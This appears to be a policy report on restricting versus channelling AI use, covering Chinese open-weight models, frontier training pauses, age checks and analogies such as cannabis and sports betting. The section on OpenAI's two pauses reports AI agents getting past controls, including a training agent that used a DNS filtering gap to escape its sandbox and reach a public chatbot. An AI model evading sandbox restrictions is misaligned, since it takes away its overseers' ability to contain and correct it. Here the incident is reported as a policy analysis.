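According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), the United States had no general ban on commercial use of Chinese open-weight models as of October 2026. Most proposals have concerned government purchasing. The China FIREWALL Act, a bill introduced on October 1, would bar federal agencies from using or buying the models or software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence budget bill would impose a similar rule on the Defense Department and cover derivative models, such as compressed or retrained versions.

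A government can enforce rules on its own purchases more easily than rules on everyone's downloads, because a seller has to sign a contract and can lose it. Such rules could also affect private customers, since a company that sells the same software to them and to the government might drop the Chinese model altogether. The weak point is that an honest seller may not know where a model came from after several accounts have altered, compressed and renamed it.

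Another approach is to place duties on hosts, the companies that run open-weight models for paying customers. Lawfare mentions making them liable for hosting Chinese models. Stout proposes that companies that provide access to models should watch for abuse, because they can see accounts, payments and patterns of use. An article in Tech Policy Press opposes a ban but argues that developers of open models should have to reduce foreseeable risks, as developers of closed ones would.

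Duties on hosts have the most effect on the largest models, such as Kimi K3, because users need servers to run them and a host can check who its customers are. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints after a model is published. Duties on hosts would not affect an 8-billion-parameter model running on a laptop, and a determined customer could avoid them by renting bare servers or using a foreign host.

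Another approach is to compete with the Chinese models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The House committees also want an American alternative, but concede that none yet matches the Chinese models on price and performance. If one did, many companies would have little reason to evade a restriction, but it would add to the supply of models that nobody can withdraw after release.

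### Where a home-run model is good enough

Chinese models are six to 12 months behind American ones, according to experts cited by WNYC, and models small enough to run on a laptop are further behind. This gap matters only for tasks that need something close to the best available model. If a task needs a fixed level of ability, a model run at home will eventually be able to do it, and people can keep using that model because nobody can recall the downloaded file.

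Companionship and other conversation are probably past that point for many users. Members of the forum that Lee and colleagues studied were already using local models for role-play before 2025, and chatbots are the most common kind of application built on uncensored models. If a government banned companion services for adults, people who would accept any model for role-play could run one on their own computer, though this would not replace a particular companion that someone was attached to. Minors could also run local models, but many would lack a suitable computer, so an age check on a popular app may still stop casual users.

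Open-weight models can also write, summarise and translate ordinary text, and running them locally offers more privacy. An employee who runs one on a personal laptop avoids sending data to an outside company, which was one of Samsung's concerns, but still puts confidential files on a machine the employer doesn't control. Making fake nude images from photographs of people also doesn't require a frontier system, as the trade in downloadable image models has shown.

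Open-weight models seem to be a weaker substitute for demanding programming and research. Chinese programmers can use strong domestic models lawfully and cheaply, yet some pay resellers for Claude. This is good evidence that the domestic models fall short for some work, though perhaps in convenience or speed as well as ability. Lindy switched entirely to DeepSeek, which suggests that other businesses can manage without the best model. Neither group is likely to do this work on a laptop, so restrictions on these uses can still be applied to servers and hosting companies.

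In medicine, the need for someone to take responsibility often limits how far open-weight models can replace restricted services. A model run at home can answer a question about a symptom, and it may be little worse than a well-known chatbot at helping a person decide what to do. In the Oxford trial, where chatbots gave people no advantage, two of the three models were open-weight. But Taboga points out that health providers need documented data handling and a supplier they can hold liable, and a downloaded model provides neither. A hospital can run an open-weight model itself if it accepts that responsibility.

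## Pauses in frontier AI development

Pausing frontier AI development means stopping or delaying work on the most capable models. A developer can't recall an open-weight model, and withdrawing a popular closed one upsets its users. A pause avoids both problems, because nobody can resell a model that doesn't exist and users keep the models they already have. But demand can still weaken a pause by giving rival developers a reason to carry on. It also gives the company that paused a reason to restart early and to press ahead with any research the pause doesn't cover.

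### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026, both times after AI agents got past its controls. The first pause, in August, followed the break-in at Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that for two weeks the company stopped reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) on the newest models it meant to release. It also put its largest training run on hold. Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down.

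The second pause began with an incident on September 20. An agent training on search tasks was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, according to the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

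OpenAI stopped that training run and later paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026). Inference means running a trained model, so staff could not use these models as agents either. OpenAI announced the pause on September 25 and ended it on October 1, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. The full pause lasted at most 11 days.

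ChatGPT and the public API stayed available, so customers had no restriction to get around. OpenAI did not resume the run in which the agent had escaped, and planned a new one with more safeguards. It also warned that it might pause again as its models improve.

### Anthropic's delay

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. On November 30, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

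Anthropic delayed pretraining its next frontier Claude model until January, but it kept selling its current models and continued other research. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to safety projects. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making future models more capable, a policy it calls an experiment.

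Amodei considers six weeks very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This is only weak evidence that the delay did not worry investors, because it is a single day's price and the company had been listed for less than two weeks.

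Outsiders can't easily tell how much work the pause delayed. In a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later training stages anyway. Another replied that after such a public promise, someone would probably blow the whistle if the pause were a sham.

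### Why six weeks may amount to two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development and campaigns for a slowdown, estimated how long dangerous capabilities would be postponed if Anthropic delayed one pretraining run but continued the rest of its research. Its median estimate, based on its model of how AI speeds up AI research, was two to three days, according to Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

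Simple arithmetic gives a similar answer. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay, and the run that starts in January will use whatever they have learned. The main loss is six weeks of help from the new model. Let w be the length of the delay and g the extra research speed that the new model would provide. The progress lost is about

w × g

If a new model that makes research 6 percent faster is delayed by 42 days, the company loses about 2.5 days of progress. This calculation is much cruder than the project's model, but it explains how a long delay can have a small effect. If each new model sped up research by 50 percent, the same delay would lose the company 21 days of work at the earlier pace.

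A leak share can't be calculated for a product with no earlier users. The nearest equivalent is the share of a delay that doesn't postpone dangerous capabilities. If a 42-day delay postpones them by two or three days, that share is about 93 to 95 percent, even if Anthropic keeps its promise exactly.

Amodei and Lifland are measuring different losses. A company that starts six weeks late may fall behind its rivals and lose customers to them, so Anthropic's loss could be large. But that loss does not mean the industry's most capable model would arrive six weeks later.

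### Longer waits and a cap on research

Amodei also proposes a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Gould and Bostock (2026) tested such waits in the AI Futures Project's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. ASI is artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. The table combines their results with Lifland's.

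| Wait before using each new model in research | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

A 14-day wait slows progress more than Anthropic's six-week delay because it applies to every new model. The effect is still limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates come from the same forecasting model, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm them. Lifland's figures are medians of very wide ranges and rest on the generous assumption that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

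The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Dario Amodei's plan for a voluntary slowdown is far too weak. He had earlier compared the AI industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) he likens the plan to that driver slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

A stronger proposal would limit the share of computing power that companies use to make models more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give the example of a company that uses 64 percent of its computing power for this research and 19 percent to serve customers. Under the proposal, 19 percent would go to the research and 51 percent to customers. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. Independent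 auditors would check each company's figures, which would also help settle doubts like those on LessWrong.

This plan would use the demand for existing models to support a slowdown. In the example, customers would get more than two and a half times as much computing power, and the company would earn money from chips it had moved from research. Customers would probably use the extra capacity, as the shortage after Kimi K3's release suggests. But if only one company kept to the cap, it could lose those customers to a rival with a better model.

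### Who wants the next model

Most consumers of AI want a good product now and see a better one later as a bonus. But a developer may lose its place in the market if a rival releases a better product first. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public on November 19, and investors paid that largely for products it has yet to build. Governments also want the next model. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the day Amodei announced the delay, gives commercial competition and national security as reasons to keep building, while also arguing for limits on superintelligence.

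In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing everyone at once.

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed Amodei's September call to slow down. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had dissented two days earlier, according to Parekh (2026) in *'All Together Now' in AI*. Amodei's motives are open to question. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when it proposed the slowdown, and he objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

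The LessWrong comments include an argument against stopping alone. If a careful company has an 80 percent chance of developing advanced AI without disaster and its rivals have a 60 percent chance, stopping while the others continue lowers the chance of a good outcome by 20 points. Stopping makes sense only if it is likely to persuade the others. If a general pause would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95 percent, the company would need to be at least 57 percent sure the others would follow. But each company may believe it is the careful one, in which case they all continue for the same reason.

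Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, respond that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and less advanced methods to steal. Export controls could also give the US some extra time. Lifland doubts this would be enough, because he thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years, much longer than the American lead. He would pause research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it.

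### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development, create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, and ban systems with any of a list of "precursor" traits. The magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use.

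That risk is hard to avoid in a law based on early warning signs. A trait can serve as a warning only if it appears before superintelligence does, and one that appears years earlier may already be present in current products. The same difficulty arises with a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), which Casar called a priority for the next Congress. Amodei points out that AI companies have for years used AI to write code for filtering training data. A ban has to draw a line somewhere between that and a model that builds its successor with no human involvement.

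If the line included existing models, the pause would become a withdrawal like the one Anthropic made in June, but for many more products and with no end date. Its opponents would include ordinary users as well as developers and investors. Congress could exempt models released before a certain date, but would have to decide how much a company could improve an exempt model before it counted as new.

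### Why people can want a slowdown and still use AI

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 percent of American adults, including majorities in both parties, said AI was developing too fast, while 8 percent said too slowly. A few days earlier, OpenAI had reported 1.2 billion weekly users.

The two figures cover different groups, since most of OpenAI's users live outside the United States, but some people must be in both. If half of American adults used a chatbot, at least 14 percent of adults would both use one and think AI was developing too fast, because 64 percent and 50 percent add up to 114 percent.

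These people are being consistent, because the poll measured opinions about the speed of development, while the user count measures demand for existing models. Someone can find ChatGPT useful for writing letters and still worry about what companies will build in three years. If that person stopped using it, they would lose a useful tool and have almost no effect on the speed of development. A law that slowed every company would affect the speed and let them keep the tool.

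The poll does not measure how much people would give up for a slowdown. Respondents give up nothing by saying that AI is moving too fast, but a long pause could delay medical treatments or cheaper services that they want. Support might also fall if a pause covered products they already use. However, high chatbot use is weak evidence that the public would oppose a pause.

### The argument that full automation is inevitable

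The best-known case that restraint is futile is *The future of AI is already written*, a 2025 essay by Mechanize, an American startup that builds training environments for AI meant to do people's jobs. The argument has three main premises.

1. Discoveries depend on earlier discoveries more than on anyone's choices. Inventors often reach the same result independently, and civilisations with no contact have developed similar technologies.
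2. People can't hold back a technology for long if it offers large benefits that nothing else provides, because those who adopt it gain an advantage over those who don't.
3. AI that fully replaces human labour would offer such benefits, and tools that only assist workers could not match them.

Mechanize concludes that full automation will come, and that people can choose only whether to speed it up or leave it to others. The company profits if customers believe this, but that does not make the argument wrong.

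The first premise is fairly well supported. For example, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. But both men could work in small workshops, whereas few organisations can pay to train a frontier model. Although independent discovery shows that an idea is hard to suppress, a project that costs billions of dollars is easier to stop.

The third premise is plausible as a claim about potential profit, since employers' demand for automation is strong. But that demand doesn't mean every job would be worth automating, as the slow payback on port cranes suggests. Most of the dispute, though, is about the second premise.

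Even if all three premises are true, they don't establish when full automation will come. The AI Futures Project accepts that people can't prevent superintelligence but wants to delay it until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). That delay could be very valuable if researchers used it to make the technology safer. Karpf goes further and denies that anything about AI's future is inevitable. He agrees that technology tends to follow the money, but says regulation affects where the money is.

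### Technologies that people held back

In her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, collected counterexamples such as human cloning, geoengineering and some kinds of medical research. She also disputes that racing is always in a developer's interest, since a technology that may destroy its owner is worth little to them. Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, argues in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people underestimate how often restraint has worked. Abandoned technologies leave fewer traces than those people built, so a list of famous inventions is a biased sample.

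The closest precedent for the 2026 pauses is in genetics. In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because the results might be dangerous. Scientists widely complied. The pause lasted about seven months, until scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced it with channelling, in the form of safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976.

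Scientists were eager to use recombinant DNA because being first could make a career, but commercial demand had hardly begun. Genentech, the first big company to use the method, was founded in 1976, and its human insulin reached patients in the 1980s. The biologists had no shareholders or customers, and many depended on public grants that could be withdrawn. The pause restrained these academic scientists but not the Soviet government, which wanted a military advantage. The Soviets were building a secret biological weapons programme that drew on the new genetics, despite having signed a treaty against such weapons.

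Nuclear weapons are a better test of governments' demand, and they give evidence to both sides. Mechanize counts them as a powerful technology that states built despite efforts to limit them. But in 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and six decades later only nine did. Several others had the means to build them but stopped, and South Africa dismantled the bombs it had built.

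Demand for nuclear weapons resembled demand for advanced AI in one respect, since a government may believe that its survival depends on having the weapon. But many of the countries that held back could rely on a nuclear-armed ally for protection instead. Bomb-making material is also scarce, and inspectors can look for it. Advanced chips are somewhat scarce too. But private companies can sell AI to the public, unlike nuclear weapons, so a government that gives up AI also gives up business.

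The United States rushed to build the first nuclear bombs because it feared that Germany would get them first, and the treaty that limited their spread came more than 20 years later. This history is good evidence that governments can keep a powerful technology in few hands for decades, but much weaker evidence that rivals can agree to stop before any of them has it, which a lasting pause on superintelligence would require.

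## When to prohibit and when to channel: the cases compared

The table compares the nine cases. "Not measured" means that nobody has counted use before and after the restriction.

| Case | Who wants it | Who bears most of the harm | Suppliers | Can a general model do it anyway? | Best lawful substitute | Leak share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023; Fable 5, 2026 | Programmers, office workers, firms | People whose data OpenAI used; unclear for Fable 5 | One company each | Both were general models | Weak in 2023, strong in 2026 | Not measured in Italy; presumably near zero for Fable 5 |
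| Character.AI's chat for minors | Teenagers, a few of them intensely | The teenagers | One company, with many rivals | Yes | Stories or a general chatbot | Not measured |
| Replika's role-play; GPT-4o | Attached adults | The users | One company each | Only if any companion will do | Good for company, poor for one particular companion | Not measured |
| Health advice and AI therapy | Patients, people in distress | The users | A few large assistants, many small apps | Yes | General chatbots, or a doctor if there is one | Not measured |
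| Automation of work | Employers (cranes), staff (chatbots) | Dockworkers; firms whose secrets leak | 10 to 35 large terminals; many chatbots | Not for cranes; yes for office tasks | Conventional cranes; approved chatbots | Not measured |
| Nudification apps | People who want the images | The person in the photograph | At least 181 websites | Yes, if its filters are weak | Tools that can prove consent | Not measured |
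| American models and chips in China | Programmers, researchers, AI developers | American security, in Washington's view | One main chip designer, many resellers | Chinese models do much of the work | Chinese models and chips | Chips about 20 percent, with a range of 5 to 73; resold access not measured |
| Chinese open-weight models in the US | Cost-conscious businesses | Hacking victims; firms that become dependent | Anyone with a copy | Yes | American models, usually dearer | No general ban yet |
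| Pauses at the frontier | Developers, investors, governments | Potentially everyone | A handful | No | Existing models | No earlier use to measure |

Only the chips have a number, and it depends on a guess about how many China would have bought without the controls.

### How much use survived

Ranked by how much use continued after a restriction, health advice comes first, companionship second and the automation of work last.

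Health advice ranks first because the Illinois law does not cover general chatbots, the main source of that advice. This follows from how the Act defines what it bans, so the ranking is fairly firm even though nobody has counted conversations in Illinois.

Companionship's second place is much less certain, because nobody knows how many of the users Character.AI lost were minors or how many now confide in another chatbot. If switching to another chatbot counts as continued use, companionship could tie with health advice.

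Workplace automation has to be ranked as two cases, heavy machinery and office chatbots. Heavy machinery clearly ranks last, since fully automated cranes have stayed off the East and Gulf coast docks under two successive contracts, although their slow payback also helped keep them out. Office chatbots could rank anywhere, because nobody has measured how many workers stop using them after a ban.

### What the tests are and where they come from

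The break-even condition for nudification apps applies to any ban. Total harm falls if b × m is below 1, where b is the share of the activity that continues, by evasion or on another product, and m is the relative harm per remaining use. To compare a ban with a supervised product, let s be the amount of supervised use and u the amount that stays unregulated, both as shares of the original use. Let h be the harm per supervised use compared with before. Channelling leaves less harm than a ban if

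s × h + u × m < b × m

If 90 percent of the activity survived a ban and each unregulated use became 1.2 times as harmful as before, a supervised product that attracted 80 percent of the original use, leaving 20 percent unregulated, would do less harm than the ban for any h (the harm of a supervised use relative to an original one) below 1.05. Channelling would therefore be better even if supervision made the product no safer, because it would keep people away from the more harmful unregulated version. If only 20 percent survived the ban, and a supervised product attracted 90 percent of the original use and left 10 percent unregulated, h would have to be below 0.13, meaning that supervision would have to remove about 87 percent of the harm.

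Most of the tests come from asking what changes these quantities. A chokepoint lowers b, and so does a large share of casual users, who give up when access becomes inconvenient. If a general model can do the job, b stays close to 1 regardless of the law on specialised products. Unregulated substitutes that are worse than the original raise m, which favours channelling as long as the supervised product draws people away from them.

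When users mainly risk harming themselves, a government should also count the benefit they get, which the inequality leaves out. An adult who talks to an AI companion every evening loses something valuable under a ban. Nudification is different because supervision can't make an image harmless if the person in it never agreed.

The tests favour prohibiting nudification apps and channelling health advice. They are harder to apply to companion chatbots for minors. The harm falls mainly on the user and general chatbots can do the same job, which favours channelling, but a government may reasonably give less weight to a 13-year-old's choices than to an adult's. The tests can also conflict in the case of chips, where a powerful chokepoint exists but the buyers are determined companies rather than casual users.

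### A measured case: age checks on pornography sites

The best measurement of what people do when a government restricts an online service comes from restrictions on pornography sites. Since 2023, 25 American states have required adult websites to verify that visitors are at least 18. Pornhub, the largest, responded by blocking all visitors in most of these states. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) uses records from a panel of about 550,000 American internet users to compare browsing before and after the blocks with browsing in states that had none. The records come from software on each device, so they include visits made through a VPN. The table shows what happened to every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 biggest sites.

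| What happened to the time | Hours |
|---|---|
| Stayed on sites that never restricted access | 50 |
| Continued on restricted sites, mainly through VPNs | 30 |
| Moved from restricted sites to unrestricted ones | 10 |
| No longer spent on adult sites | 10 |

Since 90 of the 100 hours continued, the break-even harm ratio is 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The laws reduced harm to these users if the remaining hours became, on average, less than 11 percent more harmful. But 80 of those hours were spent on the same sites as before, so their harm probably changed little. If it didn't change, the 10 hours that moved would have to be, on average, twice as harmful as before to cancel the benefit of the 10 that stopped. Nobody has measured the harm per hour on either kind of site.

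This calculation covers only adults, whom the laws did not aim to stop. If adults are entitled to watch pornography, the 10 hours they lost count against the policy. The panel has no data on minors' own devices, and the indirect evidence conflicts. People aged 18 to 24 cut back less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs, but pornography use on desktop computers fell more in homes with children than in homes without. The panel also misses private browsing and consists mostly of desktop computers, although most pornography use is on phones.

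*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, a study of Google searches in 18 states, found the same kinds of response. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the main site that complied were down 51 percent, searches for the main site that did not were up 48.1 percent, and searches for VPNs were up 23.6 percent. These percentages have different starting points, so they can't be added together. Brown and colleagues found that total time on adult sites fell by only 8 to 10 percent, so the 51 percent drop does not mean that the laws halved consumption.

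More of the remaining hours came from sites that ignored the laws than from users who evaded them. The European ban on nudification apps faces the same problem, since most of the biggest sites were still accessible on its first day.

### Channelling tools

Design rules change the product for everyone they cover and require nothing from the user. New York's list of features that companion chatbots may not use with minors is an example. But removing a feature makes the lawful product less attractive to the people who wanted that feature, so u rises. Rules against emotional pressure when someone tries to leave should raise u only slightly, because few people choose a chatbot for that. A ban on expressing affection would probably raise it more.

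Age assurance can happen on each website or on the device. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose 2026), a report for a Washington technology think tank, recommends a "child flag" that a parent would turn on when setting up a phone or later in its settings. The phone would signal to apps and websites that the user is a minor, and services with age-restricted content would have to check for the signal and block that user. Adults would not have to send anyone an identity document.

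A device check could also work when someone uses a VPN, because the VPN would not hide the signal. But it would do nothing about sites that ignore the signal, as Brown and colleagues point out. Ambrose's version is also voluntary, so it would treat a teenager with an unflagged phone as an adult and would help the children of careful parents most.

Ambrose opposes bans on chatbots for minors, mandatory time limits and age checks for all users, and prefers controls that parents can adjust. The CHATBOT Act, which Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026, would let parents set time limits and turn off rewards and notifications. Ambrose considers the bill flawed but right to give parents this role. Such controls depend on parents knowing what their children use.

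Licensing works when someone other than the user has to respect the licence, as pharmacists do in Utah. A conversation with a chatbot doesn't require such a third party. A government that licensed companion chatbots could require app stores to reject unlicensed ones, but users could still reach them through a web browser. Licensing would then work mainly on users who don't look further, though they may be the majority.

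Liability leaves the company to decide how to prevent harm and makes it pay if it fails, so the law doesn't have to define flattery or emotional manipulation in advance. It has little effect on sellers that courts can't find, such as the anonymous resellers of American models in China, or on companies with no assets left to lose, such as the bankrupt Character Technologies. Very strict liability can also drive people to unregulated models, which is the risk with New York's Senate Bill 7263.

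### Staged access and the hurried attacker

Staged access means giving a new capability to some users before others. It suits capabilities that help both attackers and defenders, such as finding flaws in software. In the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2026) models a bank and an attacker who both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank has to repair what it finds, while the attacker needs only one flaw to break in.

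A defensive window gives the bank the AI model first, so it can remove flaws before the attacker can start looking with the same tool. A bank that is liable for more of the harm from a breach has more reason to search hard during that time. But the attacker knows this, and hurries to find a remaining flaw if the bank is likely to repair it soon.

Suppose, with invented figures, that full liability makes the bank spend an extra $3 million on repairs. This would reduce the expected harm by $5 million if the attacker did not react. But if the attacker searches harder and the reduction is only $2 million, society is $1 million worse off than under weaker liability. This is why Gans finds that partial liability can be best even with a defensive window.

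A longer window makes stronger liability more attractive, because the bank can do more of its work while the attacker is still locked out. In the model's main case, full liability is best if the window is long enough. But each day of delay keeps the AI model from everyone else who could use it. If that loss is large, a shorter window with partial liability can be better, and under some conditions the best policy is immediate release or no release at all. When AI makes both sides better at finding flaws, staged access is worthwhile in more situations, but the window doesn't necessarily need to be longer.

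The results come from a theoretical model with one bank and one attacker, and apply when the bank starts with few flaws. Real attackers can choose a target that has made fewer repairs. An early-access window lasts only until another developer releases a similar model, which in the case of Anthropic's Mythos Preview took about five months. Companionship and health advice have nothing equivalent to the bank's repairs, so early access there would mainly serve to test the product on fewer people.

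### Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s

Since December 10, 2025, Australia has required social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from having accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. The law does not penalise children or parents. For its evaluation *Early days, early insights* (2026), eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 and their parents just before the ban and again about three months later.

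The share of children with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4 to 42.1 percent, and the share who had used such a platform in the past four weeks fell from 85.9 to 81.5 percent. The leak share was therefore about 80 percent for accounts and 95 percent for use. Some of the remaining use was within the intent of the law, because anyone can watch YouTube without an account. *Australia's Age Ban, Three Months In*, by Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, the evaluation's academic partner, describes the effect as "real, but partial".

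Most of the children who kept accounts had not needed much ingenuity to do so. About half (50.2 percent) said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 37.1 percent had an account that listed them as 16 or over, and 18.2 percent said an age check had got their age wrong. Only 7.4 percent had used a VPN. Children could give more than one reason. These figures are better evidence of how little platforms enforced the ban than of what determined teenagers would do if platforms enforced it properly.

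Other surveys suggest that more enforcement would lead to more evasion. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports a study of 408 adolescents in which more than 85 percent of under-16s were still using restricted platforms after three months. About two-thirds of participants had faced an age check, usually a request to state their age or provide a photo. Between 15 and 19 percent had used a fake account, and 9 to 29 percent had used someone else's.

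The regulator's earlier research was more encouraging. The Star's *Australia reports early success as under-16 social media accounts fall 37%* (2026) reported that account ownership fell from 49.7 to 31.3 percent, nearly twice the relative fall in the later evaluation. Two weeks after that report, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said too many children were still on social media and the ban was too easy to avoid, according to South China Morning Post's *Australia PM* (2026).

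Some activity moved elsewhere. The share of children using messaging services daily rose from 40.5 to 52.3 percent, and more children used Pinterest, which the regulator had not classed as restricted. eSafety found no significant change in how often children used AI chatbots. This is mild evidence against the idea that a social media ban sends children to chatbots, but few children had lost access. The survey also had no comparison group outside Australia, and its first round took place near the end of the school year, so timing may explain part of the change.

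The ban may also have made supervision at home harder. Among the parents of children who used social media, the share who did not know their child used it rose from 23.3 to 33.3 percent. Some children may have been hiding their use, and some parents may have assumed that the law had solved the problem. A ban on companion chatbots could have the same effect, and a parent who doesn't know that their child uses a chatbot is unlikely to notice that it is causing harm.

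### Legal cannabis in Canada

Canada legalised non-medical cannabis in October 2018, partly to move customers from illegal dealers to licensed shops that sell tested products. *Transitions to legal cannabis markets* (Hammond, Hong and colleagues, 2025) uses surveys of 5,656 consumers to estimate that legal sellers received 78 percent of the $6.72 billion Canadians spent on cannabis in the year to September 2022. Its estimate of legal spending was within two percentage points of government sales records.

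Progress varied across Canada. In British Columbia, the legal share of the cannabis market rose from about 37 percent in 2021 to 61 percent in 2024, according to the Government of British Columbia's *B.C. Cannabis Legal Market Strategy* (2026). Because this shift took years, a supervised AI service that wins few customers in its first months has not necessarily failed.

Use also rose. In Health Canada's *Canadian Cannabis Survey 2024*, the share of people aged 16 and over who reported non-medical use in the past year rose from 22 percent in 2018 to 27 percent in 2020, then stayed between 25 and 27 percent through 2024. A separate Health Canada survey, the *Canadian Substance Use Survey* (2026), put use for any purpose at 32 percent in both 2023 and 2025, with a decline among people aged 15 to 24. It also estimated that about 504,000 people were at high risk of cannabis dependence.

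These figures allow a rough estimate of whether legalisation reduced the total harm to health from cannabis. If legalisation caused the whole rise from 22 to 27 percent, and spending is a fair measure of use, then for every 100 units of cannabis used in 2018 there were about 123 in 2022, of which 96 were legal and 27 illegal. Total harm fell only if legal use was at least 24 percent less harmful per unit than illegal use had been. Contaminant testing and accurate labels make it plausible that legal use is somewhat less harmful, but frequent use can cause dependence whoever sells the product. The required difference would be smaller if use would have risen anyway, or if people became more willing to admit to it. The calculation also leaves out the arrests and criminal records that legalisation prevented.

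### Sports betting and the strongest objection

The growth of sports betting in the United States is the best evidence that lawful supply can create demand. The Supreme Court struck down the federal ban in 2018, and Fortune (2026) reports that the amount wagered rose from $6.6 billion that year to $166 billion in 2025. The legal market attracted young, college-educated men who had mostly stayed out of traditional gambling. These totals count every bet, including bets made with winnings, so bettors' losses are far smaller.

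Legal betting did not shrink illegal betting either, at least in dollars. Legal Sports Report's *Illegal Sports Betting Share Falling As Legal Market Grows* summarises estimates by the American Gaming Association, which represents the legal industry and benefits when states worry about illegal rivals. The illegal share of wagers fell from 40 percent in 2022 to about 33 percent three years later, while illegal wagers grew by about $20 billion to $84 billion. This implies the whole market grew from about $160 billion to $256 billion. A regulator that looked only at the share would report progress even though illegal wagers rose by nearly a third. Illegal betting might have grown even faster without legal competition.

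The harm from legal sports betting seems substantial. The American Institute for Boys and Men's *Sensible sports betting* (2026) cites research that links legalisation to lower savings and more financial distress, especially among young men and financially vulnerable households. A study described in the Stanford Initiative for Financial Decision-Making's *Sports Bettingʼs Rise and the Line Between Entertainment and Problem Gambling* found that bettors expected to break even but lost 7.5 cents per dollar. Reason Foundation, which favours legalisation, disputes the alarm and cites a household survey in which average annual gambling spending was $60 in states without legal sports betting and $65 in states with only in-person betting. Those averages are hard to reconcile with the industry's totals, and people may under-report their gambling. They also provide little information about online betting,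 where most of the concern lies.

The second part of the objection is that legal sellers become a lobby. Canadian cannabis companies have called for looser rules on packaging and promotion, according to Strategy's *More buyers turning to legal cannabis sources*. Governments that tax a product also come to rely on the revenue. If a state licensed AI therapists, the licensed companies could similarly become its main source of advice on how strict the licence should be, and withdrawing a licence could leave thousands of patients without a service.

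The main reply is that legalising betting opened a market that had been illegal in most states, while most AI channelling applies to uses that are already legal. Companion chatbots and AI health advice are legal almost everywhere, free to try and very widely used, so age checks or design rules narrow the market. The companies already lobby, with or without a licence. The betting comparison applies better to uses that the law still blocks, such as AI prescriptions in Utah, where approval could create new demand.

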